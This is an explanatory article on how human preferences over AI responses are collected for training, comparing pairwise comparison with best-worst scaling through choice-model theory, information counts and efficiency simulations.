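# Pairwise and best-worst comparisons for collecting human preferences over AI responses

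## How human choices between responses become training data

Pairwise comparison and best-worst scaling are two ways of asking people what they prefer. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two items and picks one. In best-worst scaling, the person sees three or more items and picks the highest and the lowest on some stated quality. Psychologists and market researchers used both formats long before language models existed. Companies that build language models now pay people to compare the models' answers, and use the results, mostly choices between two answers, to change how the models respond. Whether best-worst scaling would work better depends on how much information each kind of judgment gives, how long it takes, how much the order on the screen affects it, and whether one number per response can explain people's choices.

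### From a choice to a changed model

After its first round of training, on a very large body of text, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies the right name and then continues with executive orders and facts about the calendar. Turning such a model into an assistant takes more training, which is difficult because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can usually tell a better answer from a worse one, though, and they find that far easier than writing a good one themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this ability.

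Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to stop taking a prescribed antidepressant, and the model produces four responses. Response A gives a detailed plan for tapering the dose without a doctor. Response B explains the risks and sends the user to a doctor. Response C refuses to answer. Response D advises stopping at once. A program can't check these responses the way it can check the answer to a sum, so developers turn to annotators, who are people recruited or paid to judge model responses.

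The standard method comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test. They first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. OpenAI then sampled several responses from its models to each of about 33,000 prompts and had the contractors rank them. It used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

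Developers usually make a reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a score. If an annotator prefers B to A, training adjusts the network's parameters slightly to raise B's score relative to A's. After thousands of these choices, the network can score responses that no annotator has seen. The last step, reinforcement learning, depends on this because it needs far more judgements than people could supply. In an earlier OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran two million rounds of reinforcement learning against a reward model that, for their simpler tasks, was trained on 5,000 human choices.

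In each of those rounds, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the learning algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because the scores are unreliable for text unlike the reward model's training data. At OpenAI, annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

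Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in May 2023, does not use a separate reward model. The developer trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem with fewer components, and it spread quickly among groups that release open models. The annotator's task stays the same, since DPO still needs a person or an automated system to choose between the two responses.

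Models trained on human choices learn whatever annotators reward, including what they reward by accident. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise articles, the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The researchers suspected that some annotators also took copied text as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. If such a habit can shape a model, the wording and layout of the question might too.

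### Four ways to ask about the same responses

Developers can ask an annotator the antidepressant question in four main formats. One annotator with a settled opinion might give the answers below.

| Format | The question | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good is this response, from 1 to 5? (once for each) | A 2, B 5, C 2, D 1 |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two is better? (A and B) | B |
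| Best-worst scaling | Which of these four is best, and which is worst? | Best B, worst D |
| Full ranking | Put these four in order, best first. | B, C, A, D |

Every row records the same opinion, but each format keeps different parts of it. The ratings show B far ahead and A and C tied. The ranking must place A and C in order, although this annotator sees little difference between them, and it omits the size of B's lead. The best-worst answer doesn't order A and C. The pairwise answer covers only A and B, so learning anything about D, the most dangerous of the four, requires more questions.

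Ratings seem to capture the most information of these formats, and some researchers choose them for that reason. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries, of whom 1,396 went on to talk to language models and rate up to four responses to their opening prompt. Participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The researchers wanted to encourage subjective answers and record how strongly people felt. They also argued that ratings can be turned into a ranking afterwards, but not the reverse. They conceded that a slider requires more thought than a choice and adds noise, and that scores are harder to compare between people, since one participant may give a 70 where another would give a 50.

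Rankings converted from ratings in this way may differ from those annotators would give if they saw the responses side by side. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected scores on the same 1-to-7 scale for responses shown separately and in pairs, then converted both sets of scores into orderings. The orderings were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper's explanation is that annotators attend to different qualities when they can see a rival response. With the antidepressant question, for example, response C might seem sensibly cautious on its own but evasive next to B. A comparison and a pair of separate ratings may therefore measure somewhat different things, so developers cannot assume that one can replace the other.

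A full ranking keeps the responses together on one screen and yields many comparisons. According to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, a ranking of *m* responses breaks down into *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, or six for our four responses. The work of ranking grows quickly with the length of the list, so researchers often ask only for the top few or the bottom few. Best-worst scaling asks for just one response from each end, the best and the worst.

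### What a forced choice leaves out

A forced choice requires the annotator to pick an item, with no option for a tie or "don't know". Pairwise comparisons need not be forced. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, offers a tie button. Some developers ask how strongly the annotator prefers one response over the other. In early work on Claude, Anthropic used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Because the scale had an even number of points, it had no middle, and annotators had to favor one response.

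Most of this detail is lost before training. Lambert notes that Anthropic, like others, reduced the eight points to a record of which response won. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* reports that developers typically discard ties or map them to a neutral label. So even when annotators can express doubt, the dataset may record only wins and losses.

If the screen shows only A and D, an annotator who thinks both are dangerous still has to pick one. They will probably pick A, so a do-it-yourself tapering plan enters the data as the chosen response. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred a response to the alternatives on the screen. If the screen shows A and C and the annotator cannot decide, the click is nearly random, but it is recorded in the same form as a firm judgement.

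Such close calls are common because the responses often come from a single model and resemble one another. When members of Ziegler and colleagues' team, who had designed the task, picked the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Best-worst scaling and full ranking can also force choices between similar responses. With a best-worst question, the annotator doesn't have to rank the middle of the set, but still has to choose when two responses tie for best.

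### How pairs became the default

The American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published the theory behind paired comparison in 1927. His field, psychophysics, studied how sensations depend on physical stimuli, for example which of two weights feels heavier. Thurstone worked out how to use many such comparisons to place each item on a scale. The method also suited things with no physical measure, such as the seriousness of crimes. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that most reward models still use to turn choices into scores.

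Best-worst scaling is much newer. Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth introduced it in 1991, in research on how people choose. They treated the answer as a judgement about which two items in a set are furthest apart. Language researchers later adopted it. *Baby Bear* (2024) lists it, with direct rating and pairwise ranking, as one of three common ways to survey people on the sentiment of a text. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues used it to evaluate language models, alongside direct ratings and A/B tests. These are uses in annotation and evaluation, whereas pairwise comparison was already established in training.

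In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing programs on people's choices between short stretches of play. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that writers on the subject often treat this as the base method, but not all of the first language-model projects copied it. Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to pick the best of four responses, so that the time spent reading each prompt was spread over more options. InstructGPT's annotators scored and ranked groups of responses, while Anthropic showed its annotators two at a time. All of these projects trained a reward model on comparisons, and because the Bradley-Terry formula works on pairs, pairs became the standard format. DPO, which also takes pairs as input, presumably reinforced this.

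The usual argument for comparisons is that people are better at comparing responses than at scoring them. Ziegler and colleagues reported in a footnote, without figures, that their annotators struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on artificial tasks. Seven years later, *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument, citing earlier alignment work, that pairwise preferences are often easier to collect and more reliable than absolute scores.

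This is a reasonable argument against ratings, but not for showing two responses instead of four, since picking the best and worst of four is also a comparison and doesn't require a numerical rating. The point about reading effort even favours showing four. Someone who has read the antidepressant question and all four responses, and has picked B as the best, needs only one more decision to pick D as the worst.

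Newer evidence for pairwise comparisons has similar limits. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyzes HelpSteer3, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, and finds that binary preferences already hold most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference. Scores and written comments add a modest amount. The analysis favors binary answers because it tries to recover a preference, and it did not test best-worst questions. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law", which seems about right.

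### Who makes the comparisons now

Outsiders know little about how the large developers collect preferences. Lambert, who has trained open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. His account is among the more detailed available, though it is one practitioner's view.

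In Lambert's account, a developer buys comparisons from a specialist vendor. They agree on long written instructions, and the data arrives in weekly batches. A small contract might last six weeks and cost around $500,000. The developer expects to discard much of the early data, collected while its staff and the vendor's annotators are still settling on what they want. Comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so data on an older model's answers becomes less useful. Lambert thinks it likely that developers spend millions of dollars on comparisons that are never used for a finished model.

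Ordinary users also supply comparisons. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Image generators commonly show several pictures and record which one the user picks, so choosing from more than two options is already routine outside text. Comparison has also become a business. Lambert reports that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell A/B testing to companies.

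Language models now do much of the work that once needed people. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a model's judgement at under a cent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first large, documented use of AI feedback. It kept the pairwise format, with a language model instead of a person picking which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle from a written list.

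The replacement has gone further for some jobs than for others. Models now write most of the example answers for the imitation stage. For tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code, developers can reward correct answers without asking people to judge them. For open-ended prompts, some developers have a model mark each response against a list of criteria. In our example, one criterion might be whether the response advises the user to see a doctor.

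Academic studies often find that AI preferences train a chat model about as well as human ones, but according to Lambert, leading developers still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. NVIDIA has combined human preferences with model feedback in recent training. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI judgements are consistent but share systematic faults, such as models favouring their own writing. Some research suggests having models judge most of the data and people judge the difficult cases. This leaves annotators with mostly close calls, where a forced choice between two responses is hardest to make and a wasted reading is the greatest loss.

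## What an answer reveals in theory

To compare a pairwise answer with a best-worst answer, researchers need a rule that links an annotator's opinion of each response to the answer the annotator is likely to give. A choice model provides one by assigning each response a number, called its utility, and converting the utilities into a probability for each possible answer.

For the antidepressant question, suppose an annotator's utilities are 2 for B (explain the risks and send the user to a doctor), 1 for C (refuse), 0 for A (the do-it-yourself tapering plan) and −1 for D (stop at once). They follow the order of the earlier ranking and are equally spaced only to keep the arithmetic simple.

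### Choosing one response

The Bradley-Terry model covers pairs. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* depends only on the gap between their utilities, *u*(*x*) and *u*(*y*):

P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))))

Here exp(*z*) means the constant *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power *z*. The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. B is three units above D and beats it with probability 0.95. It beats A with probability 0.88 and C with probability 0.73. In this model, the 27% of choices that favor C over B are noise, which might come from haste, a misclick or a passing thought that refusing is safer.

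For larger sets the standard model comes from the American psychologist Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. It rests on a single axiom, which de Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, restate. The ratio between the probability of choosing *x* and the probability of choosing *y* must stay the same whatever else is on offer. Only one formula satisfies the axiom:

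P(*x* is best in the set) = exp(*u*(*x*)) / (the sum of exp(*u*(*z*)) over every item *z* in the set)

With two items, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. An item's weight is exp(*u*). Responses B, C, A and D have weights of 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48, so the annotator picks B as the best of the four with probability 0.64, C with 0.24, A with 0.09 and D with 0.03. B is 2.72 times as likely to be picked as C, the same ratio as when the annotator compares only those two.

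Luce's axiom is a strong restriction, and near-duplicate responses make it less plausible. Suppose the chatbot also produces a fifth response, which is B with two words changed and therefore has the same utility. An annotator who prefers the refusal, C, to B would presumably also prefer it to the copy, so C's share should stay at about 0.24. Under the formula it falls to 0.14, because the copy adds a term to the denominator. Such near-duplicates are not unusual when the responses are sampled from one model.

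### Choosing the best and the worst

A best-worst answer identifies two responses, and Luce's formula can plausibly be extended to it in more than one way. *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices* (Marley and Louviere, 2005) develops three overlapping classes of models. The maxdiff model and the sequential model matter most here.

In the maxdiff model, the annotator considers every possible combination of a best and a worst response and picks the one with the widest gap, with some noise. A set of *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1) such combinations, as *Chinese Consumers' Preferences for Attributes of Fresh Milk* explains in setting out the theory, so four responses have 12. The probability of each is

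P(*x* best, *y* worst) = exp(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) / (the sum of exp(*u*(*r*) − *u*(*s*)) over all the combinations)

The answer "B best, D worst" has a gap of 3 and a weight of 20.1. The weights of all 12 answers add up to 44.4, so the probability of this answer is 0.45. "B best, A worst" and "C best, D worst" each have a gap of 2 and a probability of 0.17. The complete reversal, "D best, B worst", comes up about once in 900 answers.

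In the sequential model, the annotator picks the best response by Luce's formula, then picks the worst of the remaining three by the same formula with the signs of the utilities reversed. B is best with probability 0.64 and D is then worst with probability 0.67, so "B best, D worst" has probability 0.43. Because the utilities are evenly spaced, this probability is the same if the annotator picks the worst response first. The order does matter for "B best, A worst", which has probability 0.158 if the annotator picks the best first and 0.167 if they pick the worst first.

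*Could the new dairy policy affect milk allocation to infants in Kenya?*, a study that used best-worst questions, presents the two models as alternative accounts of how people arrive at an answer. It is hard to tell from the answers which account is right. Even a researcher who knew the utilities exactly would need nearly 1,800 answers to the same question to tell a frequency of 0.45 from one of 0.43. Two studies that both report maxdiff estimates may also have used different formulas. De Palma and Kilani report that most software packages implement a model called "MaxDiff", but they describe the sequential formula under that name.

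The maxdiff model does have consequences that researchers can check without estimating any utilities. Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008), in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*, proved that choices follow it exactly when three conditions hold:

- The odds of an answer against its own reversal don't depend on which other responses are on the screen.
- Multiplying the probability of an answer by the probability of its reversal gives the same result for every pair of responses in a set.
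- For any three responses, the answers "*x* best, *y* worst", "*y* best, *z* worst" and "*z* best, *x* worst" have the same combined probability, multiplied together, as their three reversals. This rules out preferences that run in a circle.

If the set has only two responses, a best-worst question is just a pairwise comparison, but the maxdiff formula gives the logistic function of *twice* the gap. B would beat D with probability 0.998, where the Bradley-Terry model gives 0.95. Utilities fitted with the two models are therefore in different units, and a developer who wanted to train one reward model on both kinds of answer would have to rescale one of them. Marley and colleagues also describe a more general version of maxdiff, with a separate multiplier for each set that makes choices from it more or less noisy. A multiplier of one half for pairs gives the Bradley-Terry model. The sequential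 model agrees with Bradley-Terry on pairs without a multiplier.

The maxdiff model's advantage is that it makes the answers easy to summarize. Each answer adds the best item's utility to the log-likelihood and subtracts the worst item's. Once the sets are fixed, the answers therefore affect the estimates only through the number of times people picked each item as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst. *Models of best–worst choice and ranking among multiattribute options (profiles)* proves a result of this kind for the model. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, scored 3,207 English words and phrases for sentiment by this subtraction, and cite earlier work in which it gave results similar to those of more elaborate statistical models. They could use it because each term appeared in eight different sets. A chatbot's response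 usually appears in only one, so its count can only be 1, 0 or −1, and a reward model has to learn finer differences between responses from their text.

### One scale or two

Both models take it for granted that "best" and "worst" are opposite ends of one scale. To state this formally, let *u* be the utilities behind people's choices of the best response and *v* the utilities behind their choices of the worst, so that

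P(*y* is worst in the set) = exp(*v*(*y*)) / (the sum of exp(*v*(*z*)) over every item *z* in the set)

The single-utility assumption is that *v*(*x*) = −*u*(*x*) for every response, apart from a constant added to all of them, which does not affect the choices. Our annotator's "worst" utilities would be −2 for B, −1 for C, 0 for A and 1 for D. The same assumption can also connect two different qualities. If one number explained both helpfulness and harmfulness, the utilities behind "which is more harmful?" would be those behind "which is more helpful?" with the sign reversed.

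The assumption could fail if someone chose the best response for its usefulness and the worst for its danger. They would then rarely pick the refusal as best, because it offers nothing, or as worst, because it harms nobody. Experiments are needed to find out whether real annotators behave like this. A single pairwise question can't reveal it, because choosing the better of two responses also marks the other as worse. Researchers can detect a difference between the two scales only when annotators compare at least three responses or answer two separate questions.

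Even if the assumption is true, Luce's formula does not work equally well for ranking from the best item down and from the worst item up. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020) describes a model that Anthony Marley published in 1968, in which a person builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the best or the worst remaining item. Suppose three responses have weights 5, 2 and 1 and are ranked in that order.

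The same utilities give the same ranking a different probability depending on whether the annotator works from the top or the bottom. An annotator who works from the top picks the first response with probability 5/8 and then the second with probability 2/3, so the ranking has probability 0.417. For an annotator who works from the bottom, the reversed utilities give weights of 1/5, 1/2 and 1. This annotator picks the third response as worst with probability 1/1.7, or 0.588, and then the second as the worse of the remaining two with probability 0.5/0.7, or 0.714, so the ranking has probability 0.420.

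De Palma and Kilani prove that this mismatch is general. Suppose that an annotator has some strict ranking in mind on each occasion, though not always the same one, and that both the best and the worst choices follow Luce's axiom. Then every response must be equally likely to come out best. Their proof starts from an identity that holds for any set of rankings:

P(*x* is worst of three) = 1 − P(*x* beats *y*) − P(*x* beats *z*) + P(*x* is best of three)

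For the response with weight 1, the right-hand side is 1 − 1/3 − 1/6 + 1/8, or 0.625, while the reversed scale gave 0.588. The two sides match for all three responses only if the square of each weight equals the product of the other two. Each response's utility would then have to be the average of the other two utilities, which happens only when all three are equal.

The cause is the shape of the error distribution. One way to derive Luce's formula is to assume that a random error is added to each utility every time the annotator makes a choice, and that the annotator picks the highest total. The formula follows if the errors come from a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side. Reversing the scale puts the long tail on the low side, and the formula no longer applies. For the same reason, Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) note in *Estimating preferences for a dermatology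 consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* that a common shortcut, analysing "best" and "worst" choices as separate answers with opposite signs, is exact only if the errors are symmetric. The Gumbel distribution is nearly symmetric, and the shortcut agreed closely with the maxdiff model in their data, from 55 patients choosing the best and worst features of hypothetical appointments.

The mismatch therefore seems to have little effect on estimates, but it matters more when testing the single-utility assumption. In the three-response example, an annotator with one perfectly coherent scale would pick the bottom response as worst 62.5% of the time, but a researcher who reversed the "best" utilities would expect 58.8%. The researcher could mistake this gap of nearly four percentage points for evidence of a second scale.

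### How much one answer can tell

The simplest way to compare the formats is to count the pairs that each answer puts in order. A best-worst answer on *n* responses places the best above *n* − 1 others and the worst below *n* − 1 others. Both counts include the pair of best and worst, so the answer orders 2*n* − 3 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. That is all three pairs for three responses and, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out, five of six for four responses. The share falls as sets get bigger, to 13 of 28 pairs for eight responses.

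The five pairs from one best-worst answer give less information than five separate comparisons because some follow from others. If an annotator puts B above A and A above D, B must be above D. Five separate yes-or-no answers have 32 possible combinations, while a best-worst question on four responses has 12 possible answers. A developer who splits each answer into five training pairs and treats them as independent evidence will be overconfident.

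An answer drawn from *N* equally likely possibilities carries log₂(*N*) bits of information. A pairwise comparison therefore carries at most 1 bit, a best-worst answer on four responses at most log₂(12) ≈ 3.58 bits, and a full ranking of four at most log₂(24) ≈ 4.58 bits. Reading takes much of an annotator's effort, so it is fairer to compare bits per response read.

| Question | Possible answers | Pairs settled | Most bits | Most bits per response | Expected bits, noisy annotator | Expected bits per response |
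|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Best of four | 4 | 3 of 6 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Best and worst of four | 12 | 5 of 6 | 3.58 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 6 of 6 | 4.58 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 0.35 |

By this measure, best-worst scaling yields up to 1.8 times as much information per response as pairwise comparison. Picking only the best of four, as Ziegler and colleagues' annotators did, yields no more per response than comparing a pair. Four is the most efficient size for a best-worst set. The maximum per response is 0.86 bits for sets of three or five, and 0.82 bits for sets of six.

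Real answers will carry less information than these maximums for two reasons. An answer reaches its maximum only if all the possible answers were equally likely beforehand. If everyone can predict that D will lose, a click confirming it adds little. Annotators also make errors, which reduce the information in every answer.

The last two columns of the table show the effect of noise alone. In these columns, the developer knows that the four responses have utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1 but has no idea which response has which. The annotator chooses by Luce's formula, using the sequential model for the best-worst question. The pairwise question compares two of the four responses, picked at random. A best-worst answer then gives the developer 1.10 bits of information on average instead of 3.58, and a pairwise answer gives 0.36 instead of 1. Per response, the best-worst answer gives about 1.5 times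 as much information as the pairwise answer, down from 1.8 times. With smaller gaps between the utilities, both answers would give less information.

A count of bits also doesn't account for the time the extra decision takes, or for some bits being more useful than others. For example, a developer might care a lot about which response is best but very little about which of two bad ones is worse.

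### Distances, but no zero point

Noise in annotators' choices can be useful because it reveals how far apart two responses are. If annotators never made errors, B would beat both C and D every time, and the developer would learn only the order. Because they do make errors, a response that wins 73% of the time must be closer to the response it is compared with than one that wins 95% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to gaps of 1 and 3.

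Orme, president of the survey-software company Sawtooth Software, uses this argument against the claim that best-worst scaling yields only a ranking. He simulated 750 respondents who answered best-worst questions, with a realistic amount of error, about nine items with unevenly spaced utilities. The estimates closely reproduced the spacing. He then showed 350 people the populations of nine European countries and later asked them to pick the most and least populous from sets of four. The resulting scores placed France and the UK, with about 65 million people each, much closer to each other than to Germany or Spain. Orme's company has an interest in the method, and he acknowledges that remembering facts differs from expressing a preference, but the principle doesn't depend on his data.

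Preference datasets for language models make less use of variation between repeated judgements, because many have only one judgement for each pair of responses. Estimates of how far apart two responses score then depend on the reward model giving similar responses similar scores.

Neither kind of comparison can establish a zero point for utility, however many comparisons a developer collects. The formulas use only differences between utilities, so adding the same constant to every response's utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1 predict the same choices as −8, −9, −10 and −11. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes this for the Bradley-Terry model. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can be different for every prompt.

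A developer therefore can't tell from a high score whether B is a good response or merely the least bad of four, or whether it is better than the best response to another prompt. Asking for the worst response doesn't solve this, because one of four excellent responses still has to be the worst. The missing constant cancels out in training that only compares responses to the same prompt, but it would matter for a filter that blocked every response below a fixed score.

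Mühlbacher, Zweifel and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)*, also warn that observed choices give no grounds for comparing one person's numbers with another's. Even the size of a unit is a convention. Analysts usually set the amount of random error to 1, but some people are more careful than others, and choices alone can't distinguish a careless annotator from one with mild preferences. If a second annotator shares our annotator's opinions but is half as consistent, they will choose B over D 82% of the time, and a model fitted to their choices will put the gap at 1.5 instead of 3.

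To get a zero point, a developer has to ask for something other than a comparison. Orme suggests adding an item whose value is already known, or following the best-worst questions with a few absolute ones. In the population study, he asked people whether certain countries had more or fewer than 50 million inhabitants. The answers correctly placed the 50-million line between Italy (59 million) and Spain (46 million). Annotators judging the antidepressant responses could say whether B and then D would be acceptable to send to a user. These two answers would require little extra reading and could show whether the whole set was unsafe.

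### When no utilities fit

So far we have assumed that the utilities exist, even though they are hidden. But a reward model will produce scores for any set of comparisons, including ones that no utilities could have generated. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, give the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. Suppose a third of annotators rank three of our responses B, C, A, another third rank them C, A, B, and the rest rank them A, B, C. Two thirds then prefer B to C, two thirds C to A, and two thirds A to B. Each annotator is consistent, but no utilities could produce these majorities, because B's utility would have to be higher than C's, C's higher than A's, and A's higher than B's.

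Pukdee and colleagues prove that training on such data finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed choice frequencies. Closeness here means Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it.

That last detail matters a great deal in the circular example. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the closest model gives all three responses the same utility and predicts an even split for each pair, although every real split is two to one. If nobody compares A with B, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly by placing B 0.69 above C and C 0.69 above A. It then predicts that B will beat A 80% of the time, although two thirds of annotators prefer A. Leaving out a different pair would produce a different winner, so in a case like this the choice of pairs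 determines which response ranks first.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct for preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions. Pukdee and colleagues built two artificial sets of preferences over 16 items, one that followed the model and one that didn't, with the same closest Bradley-Terry model for both. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached that closest model in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the set that didn't.

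Giving each response a single score would also fail with best-worst questions. Each of the three circular responses is best for a third of annotators and worst for another third, so the counts cancel and a maxdiff fit also returns a three-way tie. But the raw answers are more informative. A best-worst answer on three responses is a complete ranking, so a developer could see three groups with different but consistent opinions. If each annotator judged only one pair, the pairwise data would look the same whether the circle came from disagreement between annotators or from confusion in individual annotators. The best-worst data would also violate Marley and colleagues' third condition, since three of the answers each occur a third of the time and their reversals never occur.

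A Bradley-Terry fit can contradict majority preferences even when those preferences aren't circular. Suppose the refusal, C, divides annotators. Of every 100, 50 rank the responses C, B, D, one ranks them C, D, B, and 49 rank them B, D, C. A majority of 51 prefers C to each of its rivals, so C is what voting theorists call the Condorcet winner. But B beats D by 99 to 1, and with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fit puts B first. It predicts that B will beat C about 67% of the time, although only 49% of annotators prefer B to C.

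Xiao and colleagues show that the Condorcet winner does get the highest score if developers first reduce each pair to the majority's choice. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, an old voting method that ranks candidates by how many rivals they defeat. The same holds when each pair has only one label, as is usual, and Xiao and colleagues suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice. But with one label per pair, the "majority" is a single annotator's choice. In the example, C would win both of its comparisons only about 26% of the time. Taking a majority vote first avoids that problem but discards the disagreement that would have shown how far apart the responses were. It also isn't obvious that C should win, since 49 of the 100 annotators consider it the worst of the three.

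The Bradley-Terry model can also fail because of how developers assemble the pairs. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the model is appropriate when the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt arise independently. If a developer creates the chosen response by correcting the rejected one, the two are not independent and the model may not fit. The researchers concede that independence may be difficult to test in real text data.

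Even where the model fits, the comparisons have to link the responses together. If an annotator reads our four responses as two pairs, B with C and A with D, each pair has its own unknown constant, and without further information nothing connects the two pairs. One best-worst question on all four responses connects them. A reward model can make up for some missing links by recognising similar text, but not for all of them. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on held-out pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback, using another reward model's verdicts as the correct answers. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time. The models trained on two datasets that concentrate on safety were right 74% and 75% of the time. By the researchers' measure, the comparisons in those safety datasets were less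 well connected to the test pairs than UltraFeedback's were.

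## Simulations and training experiments on efficiency

Researchers developed best-worst scaling to rank one fixed pool of items, and the older results on its efficiency come from that setting. Kiritchenko and Mohammad, for example, scored each term by having annotators compare it repeatedly with many other terms. In fine-tuning, by contrast, a developer may have tens of thousands of prompts with only a few responses each. An annotator typically compares each response once, and never with a response to another prompt.

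*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that the same difference exists within pairwise comparison. When the paper was written, Arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, so each chatbot had taken part in over 26,000 on average. A reward-model dataset with *N* responses often has only *N*/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each of *N* items from random pairs takes at least on the order of *N* log *N*. A dataset of 80,000 responses would therefore need about 900,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, but would often have only 40,000.

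A reward model can score responses that have few or no judgements of their own. It calculates a response's score from the text, so a judgement about one prompt also changes the scores of responses to other prompts. If annotators prefer answers about blood-pressure tablets that send the user to a doctor, the reward model can give a new answer of that kind a high score before anyone has judged it. Extra judgements about a fixed pool of items make those items' scores more precise, whereas in fine-tuning they have to train the reward model to recognise which features of a text matter. A comparison format that works well for scoring a fixed pool may therefore not be the best for fine-tuning.

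Most experiments on efficiency don't use human labels. Some researchers assign each response a utility, generate choices from a formula such as the Bradley-Terry model, and measure how well a method recovers the utilities. Others have a trained reward model make the choices. Both approaches are cheap, and errors are easy to measure because the researcher knows the right answer. But both derive every choice from a single number for each response, so they can show how to estimate such utilities efficiently if they exist, but can't test whether they do.

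### Tournaments for a single pool

A developer collecting a fixed number of comparisons can choose the pairs at random or use the answers so far to choose the next pairs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested both methods on 100 simulated items. The items' true values came from a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, on the scale of the Elo ratings used in chess. Ignoring ties, an item with a 100-point advantage on this scale wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point advantage wins about 90%. The simulated annotators could also declare a tie, with a probability of one third when the items were equal and less when they weren't.

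The researchers' best method, Swiss InfoGain, is based on the Swiss tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar records. It works in rounds:

1. Pair the items at random and collect a judgement on each pair.
2. Update the ratings, giving more credit for an unexpected win than for an expected one.
3. Use the ratings to predict the probability *p* that one item beats another, and choose pairs with a high value of *p*(1 − *p*). This value is highest at *p* = 0.5, when the outcome is most uncertain.
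4. Repeat until no informative pairs are left.

In simulations reported by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, judging all 4,950 possible pairs gave a correlation of about 0.96 between estimated and true values. Swiss InfoGain did even better with around 550 pairs, and it also beat random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit. They then varied the budget from 500 to 20,000 pairs and repeated the simulation 100 times. Random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain.

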